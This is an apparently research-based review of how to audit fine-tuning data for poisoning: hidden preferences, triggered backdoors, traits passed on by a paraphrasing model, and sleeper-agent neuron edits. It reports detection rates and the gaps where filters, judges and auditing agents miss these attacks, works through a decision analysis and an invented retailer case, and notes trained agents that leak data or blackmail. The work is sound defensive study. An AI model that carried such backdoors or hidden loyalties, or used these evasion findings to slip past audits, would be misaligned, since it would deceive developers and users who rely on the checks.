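The researchers also audited the models trained to prefer Reagan. They asked a few direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged all four models in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3. This control is weak for the three models that aren't Gemma-3, since they differ from it in much more than the poisoning.

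GPT-5 rarely worked out what was wrong. It identified the attack as sentiment steering in 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the model, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. A provider could hold back a model based on such a warning but would still have to find out what caused it.

An automated auditor called Petri did worse. It has one model question another at length and a judge score the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how much attention a model needed, the poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8 and the control scored 6.4. Telling Petri to look for favouritism didn't help much. The poisoned models then scored 4.0 to 6.4 and the control scored 4.5.

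Direct questioning also mostly failed on backdoored models, which favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The judge flagged something as wrong in 80% of evaluations for Gemma-3 but only 0% to 20% for the other three models, compared with 10% for the control. It never identified a backdoor from the answers to direct questions, which is unsurprising because the questions didn't contain the trigger. An auditing agent that reads the rows before choosing its questions might do better, but the published tests of such agents did not include this data. Neither did the published tests of CANARY or of the STIFLE method by Egan and colleagues.

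A drop in a model's score on an ordinary exam may be a better clue. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on it after training on clean data from Gemma-3, but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned versions. Gemma-3 scored 43% after clean data and 9% to 27% after poisoned data. The gap was smaller with data written by GPT-4.1, where GPT-4.1 Mini scored 70% after clean data and 56% to 63% after poisoned data. The researchers don't discuss these differences, and nobody has tested them as an audit. Fine-tuning can lower exam scores for many reasons other than poisoning, but a provider that has trained many models to give short answers would know roughly what drop to expect from clean data.

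### No clean rows to compare with

The main datasets contained no clean rows, so clustering and outlier detection had no poisoned minority to find. Their failure here is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on a dataset with 10% poison.

The information was available in representations of a similar kind, as Jürß and Liò showed in September. Only three months earlier, *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, had found no technique for detecting either this attack or subliminal learning. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) average over the whole dataset and supply the missing contrast from outside. They have clean models answer the same prompts, then compute

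Φ = (1/*n*) Σ [φ(*a*ᵢ) − φ̄(*q*ᵢ)],

where φ(*a*ᵢ) is the representation of the dataset's answer to prompt *q*ᵢ, and φ̄(*q*ᵢ) is the average representation of the clean models' answers to it. Subtracting the clean answers removes most of what comes from the subject of the prompt, and averaging over the *n* rows keeps any lean that they share. Finally, they compare Φ with the representations of 780 topic names and list the 20 closest.

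If the auditor knows which model wrote the data and can use a clean version of that model for comparison, this list contains a term related to the hidden preference 97% of the time and terms related to one of the other preferences in the study 7% of the time. With different models as the reference, the rates are 57% and 11%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification, is 0.83 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The list usually shows the general area rather than the exact target. For one dataset that favoured Catholicism and was written by a model unknown to the auditor, the list consisted mostly of religions, including Quakerism and the religion of ancient Egypt, plus a type of electronic display.

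All the datasets in this study carried a preference, so the 7% and 11% measure how often the method named a wrong topic, not how often it would flag a clean dataset. Any dataset, including a clean one, has a list of 20 closest topics. The method doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò, too, tested only datasets without clean rows.

Mixing in clean rows would weaken this signature, but it also weakens the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned rows among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack depended on the share of poisoned rows rather than their number. This fits the earlier experiments in which no trigger marked the poisoned rows. A developer with enough trusted data of the same kind could therefore mix it in as a partial defence. In the backdoored version, however, half of the rows were clean, and the backdoor still survived both the oracle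 judge and paraphrasing. *Phantom Transfer* did not test the clustering methods on that version.

### Preferences and conduct

Liking Reagan is far from dangerous behaviour, and even preferences like this did not always transfer. The researchers tried 30 public figures, and for only eight did training make the largest student model, with 27 billion parameters, name the target at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher. The rate did not rise for seven of them, including Pablo Picasso and Al Capone. The researchers did get one small model to claim consciousness in 56% of its answers, compared with 16% after clean training, but they didn't test any defences on that data.

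*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct. It describes training models on records of an AI agent's actions, some of them harmful. Models trained on the full records leaked information in 24.9% of tests, and removing every harmful action lowered the rate only to 24.6%. Models trained on records that were benign from the start leaked in 15.5% of tests, so the filtering eliminated almost none of the difference. However, that benign rate is still more than half the rate for the full records. The tests also covered blackmail, but it was too rare to show any effect of filtering.

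### Human readers and other judges

The researchers thought their samples looked benign, but they didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) reports that follow-up studies found people and language models can often identify subtle traces of the preference by reading the data.

Feng and colleagues also had a different judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, read a sample of the released data for Catholicism. About one row in 200 contained a word that hints at the religion without naming it, such as "grace" or "reverence". Gemini rejected about half of these rows and 2% of the others, or about 2% of the whole dataset. But when they had the same teacher write new data and screened it with Gemini, small models trained on the result named Catholicism about half as often. The judges in *Phantom Transfer* may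 therefore have failed partly because of a weakness specific to GPT-5.1-mini. However, this comparison had only one training run per setting, and about half of the effect remained.

Machine learning researchers are not very good at predicting a dataset's effects by reading it either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, they tried to predict which behaviour each of 64 datasets would induce. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%. These datasets were much smaller, at about 150 rows each, and the readers chose between possible behaviours, so an open-ended audit would be harder.

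The training method also affects how much harm the data does. Feng and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on the Catholicism data. It named Catholicism in 54% of answers when they used a small LoRA adapter and in 14% when they updated all the parameters. The tests of open models in *Phantom Transfer* used small adapters, so they may overstate the danger to a developer who updates all the parameters. For an auditor, a trial fine-tune with a small adapter takes less compute and seems more sensitive to simple preferences, but it doesn't replace a trial with the developer's own settings.

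### When the paraphraser has the preference

Paraphrasing was the most effective general defence in *Phantom Transfer*, but its effectiveness depends on which model does the rewriting. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) studied the opposite case, in which the original text is clean and the paraphrasing model has a preference. Their teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 nano, a very small OpenAI model, that favoured a particular animal. It paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any mention of the animal. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

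This model named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a model trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2.1 to 3.6 points for wolves, elephants and owls, and the result for owls could be due to chance.

The effect persisted when the text contradicted the preference. When the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased sentences calling them ugly or vicious, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the rise, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences produced a preference rate of 34.4%, close to the 31.8% before training.

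Gisler and colleagues checked whether word choice could explain the result. The word "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, but each use fitted its sentence. A second judge rejected about 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted, and a manual check of those from the hostile sentences found that the teacher had softened or reversed the criticism in at most 0.3% of the accepted rows. No human checked the paraphrases more generally, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. The teacher and student were also the same model, the condition in which subliminal learning is strongest.

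A developer who uses a model to rewrite and clean a dataset should therefore also check that model's traits, especially if it shares a starting point with the model to be trained. Comparing the text's meaning before and after the rewrite would not reveal whether those traits had passed into the data.

### Which results can be compared

The table sets out how much each kind of defender detected. "Word counts" means the word-frequency filter.

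| Kind of poison | Defender did not know the attack | Defender knew about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Odd trigger word | Judge and word counts: 100% of rows | Not tested |
| Facts about Hitler | Not tested | Judge and word counts: 100% of rows |
| Israeli dishes | Not tested | Judge: 100% of rows; word counts: 0% |
| Replies in code | Not tested | Judge with the code: 100% of rows |
| Hidden preference, row filters | Judge: 0.1–1.2% of rows; word counts: 4.1–5.1% | Judge: 1.4–5.8% of rows; word counts: 4.3–5.4% |
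| Hidden preference, average over the dataset | Related topic listed 57% of the time | Related topic listed 97% of the time |
| Animal preference in paraphrases | Not tested | No clear cue in the words |
| Animal preference in number lists | Not tested | No trace in the original model's representations |

The oracle judge's results fell from 100% on the Hitler and Israeli datasets to below 6% on the hidden preferences. This is the cleanest comparison because the judge was the same model and knew the target each time, so the fall must come mostly from the data. The ordinary judge's results on the trigger word and the hidden preferences are comparable for the same reason. The results on the replies in code don't belong in this comparison, because the judge there was GPT-5 and had the whole code.

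The 97% is the share of datasets for which the method listed a related topic, while the 5.8% is a share of rows, so the two aren't directly comparable. Jürß and Liò also assumed the defender knew the model that wrote the data, while the oracle judge knew the target. The auditing agent's 56.2% detection rate counts whole datasets and comes from different attacks, so it doesn't show that agents are ten times better than judges.

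Rates after training can be compared between defences only when the student model and target are the same. The 19.1 points for dolphins can't be compared with the 36% that remained after paraphrasing in *Phantom Transfer*, because the first is an increase over a neutral teacher and the second is an absolute rate. The models and preferences also differ.

Failure on one medium also does not predict failure on another. In the last row of the table, Hadley and Gultepe found no sign of the animal in the original model's representations of the number lists, even though they knew what to look for. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that where a hidden signal sits limits which kinds of audit can find it. Prose answers can lean towards a subject through their choice of words, which a general text representation picks up, but it can pick up almost nothing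 from a list of numbers.

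## Turning audit results into a decision

After an audit, somebody has to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or investigate further. The audit score alone isn't enough to decide, because the right choice also depends on how common harmful datasets are and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of them hostile, and uses a detector as good as the auditing agent of Egler and colleagues, which detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The detector would catch about 6 of the hostile jobs and flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real.

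Suppose that before running the same detector on a purchased dataset, a developer thinks the dataset has a 10% chance of being harmful. Of 1,000 such datasets, 100 would be harmful. The detector would flag 56 of those and 9 of the 900 harmless ones, so a flagged dataset would have an 86% chance of being harmful. Of the 935 datasets it doesn't flag, 44 would be harmful, or about 5%.

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of harm by 56.2/1, while a clear result multiplies them by 43.8/99, or 0.44, so a clear result is much weaker evidence than an alarm.

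Let *p* be the chance that the data is harmful, *L* the loss from releasing a harmful model and *C* the loss from holding back a harmless one. Holding the model back is better if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Result | Chance of harm | Hold back if *L*/*C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, alarm | 5.3% | 18 |
| Provider, clear | 0.04% | 2,300 |
| Developer, alarm | 86% | 0.16 |
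| Developer, clear | 4.7% | 20 |

If a harmful model would be 50 times as bad for the developer as losing the data, the developer shouldn't use the dataset yet, even if the audit raises no alarm. The provider can delay the flagged jobs and examine them more closely, which is a much smaller loss than rejecting them all. A second alarm from a detector with the same error rates would raise the chance of harm from 5% to 76%, but only if its errors were independent of the first detector's. Running the same agent again doesn't ensure independence, because it would probably misclassify the protein dataset as false medical information again.

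The false positive rate is uncertain. A detector with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of raising no false alarms in independent audits of 100 clean datasets. A perfect record on 100 datasets therefore still allows a rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the provider would flag 300 honest customers, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean datasets without a false alarm. The 100 benign audits by Egler and colleagues were not independent, so they support a much weaker conclusion.

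### One dataset from start to finish

In this invented example, an electronics retailer wants to fine-tune an open model to answer its customers. It has 20,000 of its own support conversations and buys another 20,000 from a supplier. A filter that checks each example separately finds nothing wrong with them.

The auditor first asks for origin records, which list who or what wrote each row, when, and any later changes. For rows written by a model, the records should also include the model's name and system prompt. According to the records, 18,500 rows come from shops like the retailer's and 1,500 from a help desk for headphones. The auditor asks for the original conversations behind 50 random rows, and they match. If 5% of the records were false, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one false record.

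Next, the auditor compares 2,000 features of the supplier's rows with those of the retailer's own. The assistant tells a customer to stop using a product in 4% of the retailer's rows and 3.7% of the supplier's, a difference of only 1.6 standard errors. But when the auditor splits the supplier's rows by source, the rate in the headphone rows is zero. That is nearly 8 standard errors from the retailer's rate, well above the threshold of about 4.4 for 2,000 features and two sources. All the headphone rows also contain ticket numbers in a format that appears nowhere else in the data.

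Each of these replies is correct, because a scratched case or a worn ear pad isn't dangerous. But the retailer also sells heaters and large batteries.

Clustering adds little. It finds 85 of the 100 rows in which the auditor planted a harmless quirk as a check. It also groups the headphone rows together, but it would do that anyway because they share a subject. The forecast is also uninformative at first. A language model reads 200 random rows, only about 15 of them from the headphone source, and predicts no safety problem. When the auditor gives it 200 headphone rows, it reports that the assistant reassures every customer.

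The auditor then trains one model on all 40,000 rows with the planned settings and a control model on only the retailer's own rows. Both answer 200 questions about dangerous faults, such as a swollen battery, with and without a ticket number in the headphone format. The control wrongly reassures the customer 2% of the time in both cases. The model trained on all the rows does so 3% of the time without the ticket number and 31% with it. The format comes from a common ticketing program, so some real customers will quote such numbers.

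The auditor traces the behaviour by computing influence scores with the harmful answers as the query, then adding up the scores by source. The headphone rows have the highest total. Retraining without them lowers the figure from 31% to 3%, while retraining without 1,500 random rows leaves it at 30%.

The costs of the training runs below assume the average price of $120 that Egler and colleagues paid. The other costs are rough guesses.

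| Stage | Cost | Result that would stop the process | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin records | A day or two of staff time | The supplier can't account for many of the rows | False records, or poison in the supplier's own sources |
| Reference statistics | Minutes of computing, hours of reading | A cue that goes with harmful answers | Features that nobody measured |
| Clusters | About an hour | A tight group on unrelated subjects with no innocent explanation | Poison in every row, or as varied as the clean data |
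| Forecast | A few dollars | A high forecast of serious harm, if other data is easy to get | Backdoors, and traits that reading can't reveal |
| Trial fine-tune | $240 for two runs | Serious harm that the control doesn't show | Triggers that nobody tried, and rare behaviour |
| Tracing | $240 for two runs, plus scoring | The harm remains after removal of the suspected rows | Harms that the query didn't cover |

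Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 200 questions, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 1.5%. The stages that need the fewest resources come first because they can make training unnecessary, and in this case the auditor also used their results to decide what to test.

Clean results from several methods are less reassuring if the methods tend to miss the same kinds of poison. If three methods had the agent's error rates and made independent mistakes, three clean results would lower the developer's estimated chance of poisoning from 10% to about 1%. But word counts, text clusters and a language model reading the rows would all probably miss an animal preference hidden in number lists, so the second and third clean results would add almost no evidence against that kind of poison.

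### Choosing a response

The retailer can delete the headphone rows, because it has shown that the behaviour nearly disappears without them. Deletion also worked on the risky financial advice, which an AI judge could recognise. However, it barely affected the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, and filtering UltraChat gave mixed results.

Rejecting a whole source discards more good rows than removing individual rows, but nobody has to decide which rows are bad. In Goodfire's test, removing whole sources reduced harmful behaviour more than removing the highest-ranked rows did. Rejecting the source makes sense when records identify it and the auditor can't identify the bad rows. It is also the safer choice if the supplier has given false information.

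The retailer could instead keep the rows and standardise the ticket numbers. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, removing the names eliminated the German backdoor. Without the distinctive format, the retailer's own warnings should counteract the constant reassurance, but it would need another trial fine-tune to confirm this.

Rewriting works best when the auditor knows what is wrong, as when Movva and colleagues reversed votes against refusals. The retailer could write conversations in which a customer quotes a headphone ticket number and the assistant correctly tells them to stop using the product. General paraphrasing is much less reliable and can introduce the paraphraser's own traits.

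If the retailer needs the model before it has fixed the data, it could limit the model to questions about orders and deliveries. It would have to enforce this limit outside the model, because an instruction to avoid safety questions might fail. Customers of one of Microsoft's hosted services can't download the models they fine-tune there, so Microsoft can still withdraw access later. None of the audit studies measures how much harm such restrictions prevent.

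Monitoring after release can catch frequent, visible behaviour, as it did with the goblins in ChatGPT's answers. It is less effective against rare triggers and against the attacks Davies and colleagues designed so that each output looks harmless. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for fixing a problem the audit has already found.

Further training does not dependably remove a backdoor either. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models for coding agents, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to restore coding skills that the poisoning had damaged. The backdoors remained after the skills had mostly or fully recovered.

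### What providers do

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including self-harm, illicit advice, propaganda and sensitive data. If too many answers fail in any category, it blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft's customers cannot change the thresholds for its checks on the data and the finished model. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft makes the partly trained model available only after a safety evaluation.

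These checks miss many attacks. Egler and colleagues trained all their attack models through OpenAI's service and report that the models evaded existing defences. Their agent detected 19.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when it could only run a standard test of harmful questions, which resembles a provider's check on the finished model.

The two companies' descriptions of these checks give no detection or false positive rates, but false alarms seem to happen. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed the checks after training on a dataset that had passed before, with the same seed and settings. The customer's current data was about planning data analysis. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A provider could catch such errors earlier by testing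 a few known clean models whenever it changes its checks.

Microsoft doesn't charge for training runs that fail its checks. This is fair to honest customers, but it also makes repeated attempts cheap. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a hostile customer who made three attempts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the detector. Providers should therefore consider a customer's attempts together.

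OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a graded response to suspicious use after release. The company may delay an answer while it runs more checks, or block one user of a customer's product. If an organisation repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI sends a warning and can cut off the organisation's access, usually after seven days. These measures apply to GPT-5 and later models, but the models OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning belong to the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI says fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January 2027, eight days after it closes fine-tuning to its remaining customers.

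For coding agents, poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) are a concern as well as poisoned datasets, and Minnich and colleagues discuss both in their November 2026 account for Microsoft. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that account, reports backdoors that succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some of the poisoned models outperformed clean ones on standard coding tests, so a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. Syros and colleagues add that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

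Someone can also tamper with a model without using training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, though advanced AI agents can detect the edits. Microsoft also offers malware scanning for prominent models in its catalogue, but a scanner that looks for malicious code would miss behaviour stored in the weights. A developer who audits a dataset must therefore also check where the starting model came from.

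### Privacy and cost

Customers may object that their data contains medical records or trade secrets, which they uploaded for training, not inspection. A dataset-level audit can expose more of this data than a simple filter. The summariser in the agent's toolset copies suspicious rows word for word, and in the example of 10,000 jobs, staff would have to look at data from about 100 honest customers.

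One reply is that the provider already has to process the data to train on it, and can automate most of the audit. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces dedicated to each customer, in the same region as the customer's service. It stores no training data for the evaluations, only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. A provider could also ask permission before a person reads any rows, and reject the job if the customer refuses.

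Keeping only the audit verdict protects privacy but makes later investigation harder. If a model misbehaves six months after release, the provider can't trace the behaviour to rows it no longer has, or audit them again with a better method. As a compromise, the provider could keep a cryptographic hash of the dataset file while the customer keeps the file itself. After an incident, the provider could ask for the file and use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed.

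The computing cost of auditing is small compared with that of training. 10,000 basic audits at $1 each would cost $10,000, while the fine-tunes at $120 each would cost $1.2 million. But the basic audit detects far fewer attacks than one with the full set of tools, which probably costs more. Staff time could easily be the larger expense. If each of the 106 alarms took two hours to review, the provider would spend about 38 hours for every real attack it found. Honest customers would also have to wait for the reviews.

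### Outside assessment

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine both finished models and how developers train them, including the fine-tuning data. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. It argues that developers' own teams are rushed and have little commercial reason to look for a problem users can't see, and that even a thorough internal audit would lack credibility because the evidence is confidential. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its arguments apply equally to an audit for poisoned data.

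Access to the data is the main obstacle to an outside audit. Apollo Research suggests that an assessor could start with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently. The second option would also help trace harmful behaviour. For more confidential data, the assessor could send grading prompts to the developer, who would run them and return the scores. But prompts that grade rows one at a time are another pointwise check and could miss the patterns that most need an outside audit, so the assessor should also request statistics for groups of rows and results from trial fine-tunes. Apollo acknowledges that improving the prompts will almost certainly require seeing some raw data.

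Apollo also warns about developers who respond to each bad result by changing the training until the result improves. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can produce a model that passes the tests without being safe. The retailer would run this risk if it kept deleting rows until the model answered its 200 questions well. It should keep a second set of questions for a final check, and a record of every change that an outsider could review.

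Apollo expects such assessments to cause little delay because they can run alongside training. Finding qualified assessors may be harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that there are few of them and no technical standards for evaluating advanced capabilities. Having outsiders review the evidence without repeating the tests takes fewer resources. OpenAI did this for some experiments that few outside organisations had the infrastructure to run, and the reviewers identified gaps that mattered to its decisions. A small developer could show an outsider its origin records, thresholds and test results without handing over the dataset.
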